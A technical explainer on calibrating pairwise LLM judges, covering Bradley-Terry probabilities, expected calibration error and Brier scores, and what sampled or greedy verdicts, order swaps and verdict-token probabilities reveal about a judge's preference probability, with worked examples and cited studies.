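# Calibration of pairwise generative reward models: what verdicts, votes and stated confidence say about a judge's preference probability

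## What is a pairwise generative reward model, and what would make it calibrated?

A pairwise generative reward model is a language model that compares two responses to a prompt and writes out which is better, usually after reasoning in text. Researchers also call it an LLM-as-a-judge, an autorater or a judge. Its final choice, A or B, is the verdict, and the text before the verdict is the reasoning trace.

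Judges are used in the later stages of training a chat assistant, after a model has learned to predict text. The classic method for these stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's ratings. A judge can replace the human labellers or the reward model. A verdict is only a decision, but both jobs often require a probability, either that people prefer a given response or that a given verdict is right.

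### Preference pairs and the scalar reward model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the labeller preferred. The standard kind is the scalar reward model, which takes the prompt and a single response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into the score.

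A score of 4.2 means nothing alone. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Developers train the model by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which is equivalent to maximising the probability the model gives to the recorded choices.

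A scalar reward model therefore supplies a probability for any pair, but that probability may be poor. The formula assumes that each response has a single strength, so it cannot represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model can also rank most pairs correctly while its score differences are far too large. Finally, the labels normally record which response was chosen but not how strongly it was preferred, and the same information is lost when a judge supplies the labels.

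### What a judge does, and where developers use it

In *J1*, for example, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges from two of Meta's open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The judge receives an instruction and two responses, writes its thoughts, and ends with a verdict. In their thoughts, the trained models tend to list criteria, write their own reference answer, check the responses against it, and then compare the responses.

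The training data consist of 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user requests. For the worse response, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and then answered that version. The other 5,000 pairs use problems from the MATH dataset, where the worse response is a solution with the wrong final answer. Because the better response in every pair is known, a program can check the verdict. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. It receives a further reward of 1 only if it picks the right response in both orders of presentation. This is meant to prevent order effects, in which the preference changes merely because the responses have swapped places.

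These rewards don't depend on how likely the verdict was to be right, so a correct verdict on a near coin toss earns the same reward as one on an obvious pair. Every pair also has one fixed winner, even when the request was a matter of taste. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a variant in which the judge writes a score for each response, but the reward still depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of three points has no fixed meaning as a probability. With random sampling, the same judge may also return different verdicts on the same pair. Each verdict is one draw from an implicit probability q, which may not be the probability that anyone wants to know.

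Developers use judges to label data, to reward or select a model's answers, and to evaluate models. Human preference data are expensive, and Lambert reports that many developers turned to judges to create preference data. During reinforcement learning, the verdict can serve as the reward that the policy learns from, and when a finished model produces several candidate answers, a judge can help to pick one. Evaluation is probably the most familiar use. In MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, the judge is prompted to compare two assistants' answers, give a short explanation, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie.

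It is not settled whether judges are better than scalar reward models at picking the better response. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail on evaluations of reward models. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the 70B version of J1 with a scalar model from DeepSeek on a benchmark that mixes human votes with checkable answers. J1 scored higher overall, 69.6% to 67.5%, but the scalar model scored higher on the human votes, 68.3% to 66.3%. These figures all measure accuracy, which depends only on the verdicts.

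### Two things the probability could be about

The target probability, written p*, is what the judge's number should match. It can be either of two quantities, and they behave differently.

Suppose a user asks for a two-line birthday message to a colleague. Response A is warm, response B is a joke, and of 1,000 people asked, 500 prefer each. The target, p*, is the share of the population that prefers A, which here is 0.5. A judge that reports 0.5 is exactly right, and one that reports 0.9 for either response is wrong. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target this way, as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one response to the other. On this account, a good judge should distinguish a 50/50 split from an 80/20 preference, and both from an objectively certain case. The definition depends on naming a population, because schoolteachers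 and the users of a chatbot website may divide differently over the same two messages.

Now suppose the prompt is 17 × 24, response A gives 408 and response B gives 398. Response A is right, so there is no need to poll people. A judge that reports 0.5 here has failed to do the multiplication. More or better reasoning would remove the judge's uncertainty, but it would not remove the public's disagreement about the birthday message. Statisticians call uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic.

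For mathematics, the useful target is the chance that the verdict is correct. Any single verdict is either right or wrong, so this chance only has meaning over a group of verdicts, such as all those to which the judge attaches 0.8. A judge that tosses a coin on every mathematics pair and always reports 0.5 is right half the time, so its stated probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between 408 and 398.

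The targets can also differ on a single pair, since a fluent but wrong proof may win most of the votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, assume that human experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption is reasonable for experts with time to check, but less so for casual users.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

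A judge is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability c, the event happens in a fraction c of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a classifier as

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A preference share is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers response A.

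A judge's number may be the probability that response A is better or the probability that its verdict is correct. Either can be converted to the other, so a verdict of B with confidence 0.8 gives A a probability of 0.2. The order of the two responses is also arbitrary. As *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, a pair labeled "A preferred" is the same datum as the swapped pair with the opposite label, and in theory the swap does not change the calibration error. In practice, a judge with an order effect can give the same response a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so a report of its calibration should state how the evaluators handled order.

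No finite test set can check the condition at every value of p. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins by reported probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average report and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average report in bin m|

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n the number overall.

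The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0, so it needs no bins. Lower is better, and a judge that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

A small example shows how the two behave. A judge gives verdicts on 200 pairs. It reports confidence 0.9 on 100 of them and is right on 72; it reports 0.6 on the other 100 and is right on 60. In the 0.9 bin the gap is 0.18, in the 0.6 bin it is zero, and each bin holds half the cases, so

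ECE = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.09.

For the Brier score, a right verdict at 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the first hundred pairs average (72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.234. At 0.6, a right verdict adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36, so the second hundred pairs average 0.240. The Brier score is the mean of these two averages, 0.237.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

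This judge is right on 132 of the 200 pairs, or 66%. Suppose we keep its verdicts but replace every stated confidence with 0.66. All the cases then fall in one bin, where the average confidence equals the observed accuracy, so ECE is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same procedure for classifiers and calls it absurd, because it makes calibration perfect and leaves accuracy unchanged while discarding the information about which cases are doubtful. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the procedure requires only the overall rate of correctness, not labelled validation data. If the number is instead the probability that response A is preferred, and the test set contains every pair in both orders, even that rate is unnecessary. The base rate is then 0.5 by symmetry, so a program that outputs 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero.

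The remedy is to read ECE together with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) states this condition formally. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7 and the judge reports r, the expected score is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is smallest at r = 0.7. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both give an expected score of 0.25. The logarithmic score, which takes the log of the probability given to the observed outcome, is also strictly proper and penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. The Bradley-Terry training loss is a logarithmic score.

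Applied to the 200 pairs, the two measures separate three ways of attaching numbers to the same verdicts:

| Reported probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the judge gave them | 0.09 | 0.2370 |
| 0.66 for every verdict | 0 | 0.2244 |
| 0.72 and 0.60, the observed frequencies | 0 | 0.2208 |

The last two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores, because the judge's two groups of verdicts differ in reliability and the constant 0.66 hides that difference. The judge's own numbers had a worse Brier score than the constant, even though they contained some information. The gap of 0.0162 between the first row and the last comes from miscalibration, because the judge's probabilities were off by 0.18 on half the pairs, and 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0162. The remaining 0.2208 reflects how hard the outcomes are to predict from the judge's two levels of confidence.

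That remainder is why the Brier score cannot replace ECE. A perfect judge scores 0.25 on pairs that divide the public evenly, the same score an uninformed judge gets on arithmetic. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, make the general point that squared error rewards truthful predictions but does not measure calibration, since a calibrated predictor's error need not approach zero as the sample grows.

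They also prove that ECE can rate a constant prediction as better calibrated than the true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is computed without bins, grouping only identical reports. A predictor that reports every true probability exactly will almost never repeat a number, so each group holds one case with an outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 1/3. A predictor that always reports 0.5 has an error close to zero on a large sample. Binning reduces the truthful predictor's measured error, but the constant predictor keeps its advantage, and the result then depends on the number of bins. Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement that splits the predictions at a random threshold, squares the total error on each side, and averages over thresholds. Its expected value on a random sample is lowest when the predictor reports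 the true probabilities.

Calibration also depends on which group of pairs it is measured on. For example, a judge might report 0.8 confidence on every pair in a test set that is half mathematics and half chat, and be right on 60% of the mathematics pairs and all of the chat pairs. It is calibrated overall, but overconfident on mathematics and underconfident on chat.

A judge's calibration cannot be inferred from its accuracy. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs and always reports 0.99 has an ECE of 0.29, while one that is right on 55% and always reports 0.55 has an ECE of zero. Raising every confidence from 0.6 to 0.95 changes no verdicts, so accuracy stays the same. In image recognition, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a small, old network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. One explanation they offer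 is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. Judges are not image classifiers, but if they became overconfident in the same way, their accuracy scores would not show it.

### The objection from human disagreement

Measuring calibration requires an outcome to check against. When people disagree, benchmark builders often treat the majority vote as the truth. Baan et al. (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes even the best possible predictor look miscalibrated. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs. An oracle that knows the vote shares reports 0.7 every time. Measured against the majority label, it is right on all 100 pairs, so its confidence appears to be 0.3 too low. To bring its ECE to zero, it would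 have to report 1.0 and overstate the share of people who prefer the first response.

They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. An oracle with access to the human vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label. RoBERTa, a trained classifier that was right 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the oracle. A standard correction that rescales the classifier's confidence cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance for each item. With two responses, it is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the share of votes.

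The objection is decisive against majority labels on contested pairs, but it is weaker when each pair carries the vote of one person drawn at random from the population. Across many pairs with a true share of 0.7, about 70% of these votes will go to the more popular response, so the oracle comes out calibrated. Checking whether the judge is right about a particular pair requires many votes on that pair, which Baan and colleagues concede most datasets do not have. The objection does not apply to the mathematics pair, because its label is the truth rather than a summary of opinion.

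### The test sets

The way a test set is labeled therefore determines which target it can measure. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, covers both targets. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other part matches a correct answer with an incorrect one, using questions whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following.

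JudgeBench focuses on factual and logical correctness. It has 350 pairs of responses from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces its successor, in which most tasks involve picking the best of four responses.

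Anyone who claims that a judge is calibrated has to specify the dataset, because the same judge's accuracy can differ widely between these sets. The 70B version of J1 picked the right response on 93.3% of RewardBench and 72.9% of the checkable part of PPE. If it stated 90% confidence in every verdict, it would be slightly underconfident on RewardBench and overconfident by 17 points on that part of PPE.

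Li and colleagues measure preference shares using JudgeLM, a corpus of about 105,000 prompts with responses from 11 open language models. For their evaluation, they took 1,000 prompts and collected ten labels for each pair of responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the measured preferences all come from one model simulating different people.

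## What does one sampled verdict reveal?

A judge that reasons before deciding first samples a reasoning trace z, token by token, and then samples a verdict from probabilities that depend on z. *Think-RM* (2025), which trains judges to write long traces, likewise treats each run as a joint draw of a trace and a preference.

The implicit probability q averages over all the traces the judge might have written. Let x stand for the judge's whole input, including the order of the two responses. The implicit probability of a verdict for A is then

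q(x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(A | x, z)

Suppose the judge could write only three traces about the two birthday messages. It writes about warmth with probability 0.40, and then chooses A 90% of the time. It writes about humour with probability 0.35 or about brevity with probability 0.25, and in both cases it then chooses A 10% of the time. Its overall probability of choosing A is therefore q = 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.42.

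A real judge has far too many possible traces for this calculation. If a trace is 100 tokens long and the model has just two plausible choices at each token, there are 2^100 possible traces, or about 10^30. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, call the exact calculation intractable for this reason. They also distinguish q from the probability that the same model would give an answer without any reasoning, which involves no sum over traces. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) used the same formula earlier for models that answer questions.

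Feng, He and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to human preference data in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. These data record which response people chose but contain no reasoning trace, so the trace is a latent (unobserved) variable that the model has to average over. Their model reasons about each response separately, which makes the preference probability a ratio of averages. They estimate these averages by sampling traces.

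### How far one draw narrows q

Let q be the probability that the judge picks A in a sampled verdict, and suppose we treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After one verdict for A, the probability that q lies below any value c is c². The central 95% interval therefore runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99. q still has a 25% chance of being below 0.5, in which case the judge would pick B more often than A over many samples.

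Real judges often favor one response more consistently than this prior assumes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare the same responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at a temperature of 1. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. Under the uniform prior, the figure would be 25%.

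The rates varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the tasks. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie. A reader can't tell from one verdict whether the pair is stable or unstable. The study is small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. He also randomised their order between trials, so some of the variation may be due to order rather than sampling.

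More samples would narrow the interval for q, the judge's probability of choosing A, but they wouldn't show whether q matches people's preferences. A judge that always chooses A has q = 1 even if most people prefer B.

### Greedy decoding follows one trace

Instead of sampling, many evaluators use greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the model always takes the most probable next token. This produces one fixed trace and verdict, so in principle repeating the query adds no information.

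The greedy verdict may differ from the one the judge would return most often under sampling. In the birthday example, suppose the three traces differ from the first word onward. Greedy decoding follows the trace about warmth, because 0.40 is the largest of the three probabilities, and returns A every time. A sampled judge would choose B 58% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) shows the same effect in a word problem about ticket sales. The greedy trace ends in a wrong answer, although the model gives substantial probability to another line of reasoning that ends in the right one.

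A long greedy trace may also be very unlike what the judge usually writes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model whose most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step. Over 20 steps, sampling would reproduce the greedy text about once in 8.6 million attempts (0.45^20).

In practice, even greedy verdicts sometimes change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. He suspects causes such as rounding differences when a server processes several requests together, but did not isolate them. These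 changes can't replace sampling, because nobody has set the probabilities with which they occur.

### The cost of reporting a decision as a probability

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and the judge's implicit probability matches, so q = p* = 0.7. If we ask the judge once and record its verdict as a probability of 1 or 0, that recorded probability still scores poorly. The table gives the expected Brier score against the preference of one randomly chosen person.

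| Reported probability that A is preferred | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 or 0, according to one sampled verdict | 0.42 |
| Always 1, the likelier side | 0.30 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |

A sampled verdict has a loss of 1 whenever it disagrees with the person. The judge chooses A while the person prefers B with probability 0.7 × 0.3, and the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.42. Always choosing A has a loss of 1 for the 30% of people who prefer B, so its expected loss is 0.30. Both are worse than reporting 0.5, which expresses no preference.

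A proof by Li and colleagues separates the causes. For a single pair, the expected Brier score is

(average report − p*)² + variance of the report + p*(1 − p*)

The last term comes from disagreement among people. It is 0.21 here, and no report can reduce it. The sampled verdict is right on average, so its first term is zero, but it varies between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.21. Being right on average is useful when sampled verdicts serve as training labels. Always reporting 1 has no variance but is 0.3 too high, which adds 0.09. If a greedy trace ended in B and we reported 0 for A, the report would be 0.7 too low, which would add 0.49 and bring the score to 0.70.

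The result also holds for probabilities other than 0.7 and scoring rules other than the Brier score. As Li and colleagues point out, whenever p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, reporting 0 or 1 is strictly worse than reporting p* under any strictly proper scoring rule. This follows from the definition of such a rule. Choosing between 0 and 1 at random doesn't help, since it only averages two worse scores. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is infinite, because a report of 1 gives zero probability to an outcome that sometimes occurs.

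The size of the loss depends on how divided people are. If q and p* are both 0.95, the sampled verdict scores 0.095, always naming A scores 0.05, and reporting 0.95 scores 0.0475, so rounding to the likelier side adds only 0.0025. On an evenly split pair, sampling a verdict and always naming A both score 0.50, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

If only one answer in a pair is right, as with a question like 17 × 24, a correct verdict reported as certain gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible. But reporting certainty still worsens the average score over a group of verdicts that we cannot tell apart when some of them are wrong. If 70% are right, reporting every one as certain gives an average Brier score of 0.30, while reporting a confidence of 0.7 gives 0.21.

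### Order effects

The input x includes the order of the responses, so a judge with an order effect has a different implicit probability in each order. Unlike repeating the same query, asking again with the responses swapped can provide evidence of this effect.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, with greedy decoding and brief reasoning. Swapping the responses changed which one the judge preferred on 31.5% to 50.4% of the pairs, depending on the judge. As a control, they repeated 100 of the queries in the original order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the responses in those 100 pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts.

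The effect of presentation order varies widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judgments failed to reverse properly when the responses were swapped on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and on 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on summaries of news articles and found that the direction of the effect varied less than its strength. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent judgments on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent judgments on 142 pairs and chose the second summary on 68 of them, and its estimated bias was close to zero.

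Order effects do not always change the overall result. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash-Lite in both orders, and the same model won overall in every run. He cautions that the difference in quality may have hidden an order effect on closer pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are linked to how close the responses are, and that the pairs that produce most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking models. This is a reasonable defence of using judges to rank models, but it is less helpful when we need probabilities, because a verdict of 0 or 1 is furthest from the true probability when the responses are evenly matched.

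### Symmetry deviation

If the judge gives a probability rather than a bare verdict, we can measure the order effect on each pair. Li and colleagues do this with the symmetry deviation:

symmetry deviation = p_orig + p_swap − 1

Here p_orig is the probability that B is better when B is shown second, and p_swap is the probability that A is better after the swap, when A is shown second. If order makes no difference, the two must add to 1 because they refer to opposite outcomes. A sum above 1 means that the judge favours the second position, and a sum below 1 means that it favours the first.

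Suppose the judge gives B a probability of 0.7 in the original order and gives A 0.3 after the swap. B still has 0.7, so the pair is consistent and the deviation is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. On another pair, the judge gives B 0.8 in the original order and A 0.6 after the swap. B's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, which changes the verdict from B to A, and the deviation is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The deviation is therefore the amount by which B's probability changes when B moves from second place to first.

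A judge can also have an order effect without changing its verdict. If it gives B a probability of 0.9 in the original order and 0.6 after the swap, B wins both times, but the deviation is 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore report both the share of consistent verdicts and the average absolute deviation, so that opposite effects do not cancel. When they asked Qwen-2.5-7B to state a probability without reasoning first, only 49.6% of its verdicts were consistent, and the average deviation was 0.35. With reasoning, consistency rose to 64.0%, but the deviation fell only to 0.31. A small deviation does not guarantee a good judge, since a judge that always reports 0.5 has a deviation of zero.

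### What flips and agreement mean

When greedy verdicts are stable on repetition, a change in the preferred response after swapping the order shows that the preference depends on order. It does not show which verdict is right, or that the two responses are equally good. With sampled verdicts, a single flip is weaker evidence of an order effect, because a judge with q = 0.7 in both orders would still give conflicting verdicts 42% of the time. To separate an order effect from sampling variation, we would have to sample several verdicts in each order.

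Agreement between the two orders is also limited evidence. If order has no effect and the judge samples A once in each order, the uniform prior gives a 95% interval for q of about 0.29 to 0.99. Even a perfectly stable preference can be wrong. A judge that prefers longer answers, for example, will choose a longer wrong answer in either position. In the JudgeBench experiment, Shaik and colleagues found that the original verdict was correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict did not flip, compared with 47% to 51% of those whose verdict did. Agreement was a useful sign, but at least three in ten of the consistent verdicts were wrong.

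One run contains some information about whether the verdict will flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal state just before it wrote its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict did not, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the flipping pair between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than a classifier that combined the judge's stated confidence, its verdict-token scores and the lengths of the responses. The method requires access to the judge's internals, and was tested only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

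### Averaging over the two orders

The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and combine the results. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random. This is sensible in a tournament, which needs a winner. But as a probability, 0.5 would be better than a random 0 or 1, which has the drawback described above.

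*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes between combining a judge's results from the two presentation orders before taking a verdict and combining them afterwards. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65 and A wins. If we turn each probability into a verdict first, each response gets one vote and the result is a tie. Averaging first takes into account that the judge preferred A much more strongly in one order than it preferred B in the other.

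The average no longer depends on which order we call the original, but it may not equal the probability that an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose A leads by 2 in the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a probability of 0.88, and the judge adds 1.5 to the score of whichever response comes first. A then gets 0.97 when it is first and 0.62 when it is second. The average is 0.80, which is closer to 0.5 than the unbiased 0.88.

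Averaging over both orders does not correct a preference for length or style that is the same in each order. *DIAL* (2026) therefore first estimates the order effect, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to match the judges' results to human preferences.

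## Can the probability be read from the verdict token?

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When the judge is about to write A or B, we could record the probabilities of those two tokens instead of sampling a verdict. This takes almost no extra compute and seems to give the judge's preference probability, which a single sampled verdict doesn't show.

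Some of the probability usually goes to other tokens, such as a space or a bracket, so we divide by the total for the two verdicts:

verdict-token probability of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20, the verdict-token probability for A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The margin, log P(A) − log P(B), is 1.10. The sigmoid of the margin is the verdict-token probability, so the margin plays the same role as the difference between two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

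Evaluators already read probabilities from the verdict token. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic chat benchmark, computes its headline win rate from the probabilities of a single output token (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026, *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*).

### After reasoning, the reading covers one trace

When a judge reasons first, the verdict token's probability depends on the trace z that the judge has just written. This probability is P(A | x, z), whereas the implicit probability q averages over all the traces the judge might have written. The trace has usually named the winner before the verdict. If its last sentence is "Response A is therefore clearer and more accurate", the model only has to copy the answer.

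Suppose that 70% of a judge's traces argue for A and 30% argue for B, and that each ends with a verdict-token probability of 0.99 for the response it favours. Then

q = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

Every reading gives A a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, so none is close to 0.70. A reading of 0.99 correctly describes how likely the judge is to write A after this trace, but we wanted to know how likely it is to choose A across all the traces it might write.

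If 70% of people also prefer A, the expected Brier score of one reading is 0.41, barely better than the 0.42 for a sampled verdict alone and far worse than the 0.21 for reporting 0.7. Averaging the readings over many traces would recover q, but when every reading is close to 0 or 1, this is almost the same as counting verdicts.

A verdict-token probability of 0.99 is justified when the reasoning trace contains a correct calculation that 17 × 24 is 408. But the token can have the same probability when the trace merely adopts warmth as the criterion for a good birthday message.

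### How far reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which specialises in evaluation. The judges either scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. They did each task with and without writing a short explanation first. For pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench, the researchers recorded the probability of each possible judgment at the token where the judge gave its answer.

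For GPT-4o and Llama, they report the average standard deviation of these distributions. With two options, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for certainty. These are the figures for naming the better response:

| Judge and test set | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
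| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

A standard deviation of 0.002 corresponds to a token probability of 0.999996, and one of 0.065 to about 0.996. GPT-4o was therefore rarely undecided even without an explanation, although these are averages, and a few close pairs may account for much of the spread. In the two scoring tasks, the spread was also always wider when the judge gave no explanation. Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in 2022 in their work on Constitutional AI, which uses a model's preferences as training labels.

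Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the judge committing to one trace, which removes its initial uncertainty. Their judges wrote each explanation by greedy decoding, so every measurement covers a single trace. The results show that the verdict is nearly fixed once the explanation exists, but not whether other explanations would have led to the same verdict. q could still be 0.7 on a pair where the measured spread is almost zero.

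Explanations also changed how the order of the responses affected GPT-4o's preference. Swapping the two responses on RewardBench moved the preference by about 0.09 on average, with or without an explanation, but the average squared movement was 0.083 with explanations and 0.037 without them. So with explanations, a small share of pairs moved almost all the way from one verdict to the other, while more pairs moved part of the way without them.

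### What the distribution is good for

The probabilities contain useful information. Wang and colleagues compared the mode, which is the single most probable judgment, with the mean, which weights every possible judgment by its probability. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, and much of its advantage came from breaking ties. When Llama scored RewardBench responses separately and without explanations, both responses had the same most probable score in 35% of pairs. The mean picked the better response in 69% of those pairs.

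This result is less relevant to a judge that chooses between A and B. With only two options, the mean is the probability of the verdict token for A, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when A is the mode, so the two methods can't disagree about a single prompt. In this setting, the mean's advantage came from averaging over both presentation orders before choosing a winner. The 92 wins are evidence that token probabilities help identify the better response, but they could help even if verdicts given a probability of 0.8 were right only 60% of the time.

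Whether the judge should explain itself depends on the task and the model. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges named the better response instead, GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench without an explanation (90.5% against 88.6%), but all three small judges did worse on both test sets. Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder for a judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the narrower distribution.

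An explanation can also make a judge's verdicts more accurate but its probabilities worse. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3% when it gave an explanation, but the squared error of its probabilities, measured against the average of the human votes, rose from 0.101 to 0.136. On RewardBench, its squared error rose from 0.077 to 0.094. Explanations reduced Llama's squared error from 0.214 to 0.187 on RewardBench and from 0.135 to 0.126 on MT-Bench. However, squared error also falls when a judge gets better at separating good responses from bad ones, so Llama's probabilities may have become too extreme even as its verdicts improved.

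A finer scale sometimes reduces error. When GPT-4o could choose among five options, from "much better" to "much worse", and gave no explanation, its squared error on MT-Bench fell to 0.087. On RewardBench, where every pair has a definite winner, the same change raised the error from 0.077 to 0.106.

If the target is the share of people who prefer a response, the judge's distribution should be widest where people disagree. Wang and colleagues checked this on 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes each, using a scale that allowed ties. The spread of GPT-4o's distribution had a correlation of 0.27 with the spread of the votes when the judge gave no explanation, and 0.19 when it gave one. Llama showed no significant correlation with or without an explanation. Leaving out the explanation widens the distribution, but the wider distribution does not necessarily reflect human disagreement.

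### A token that copies the decision

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that fact-check claims by choosing one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" for claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting. Xu tried to find out whether "conflicting" had been a close second by examining the verdict-token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

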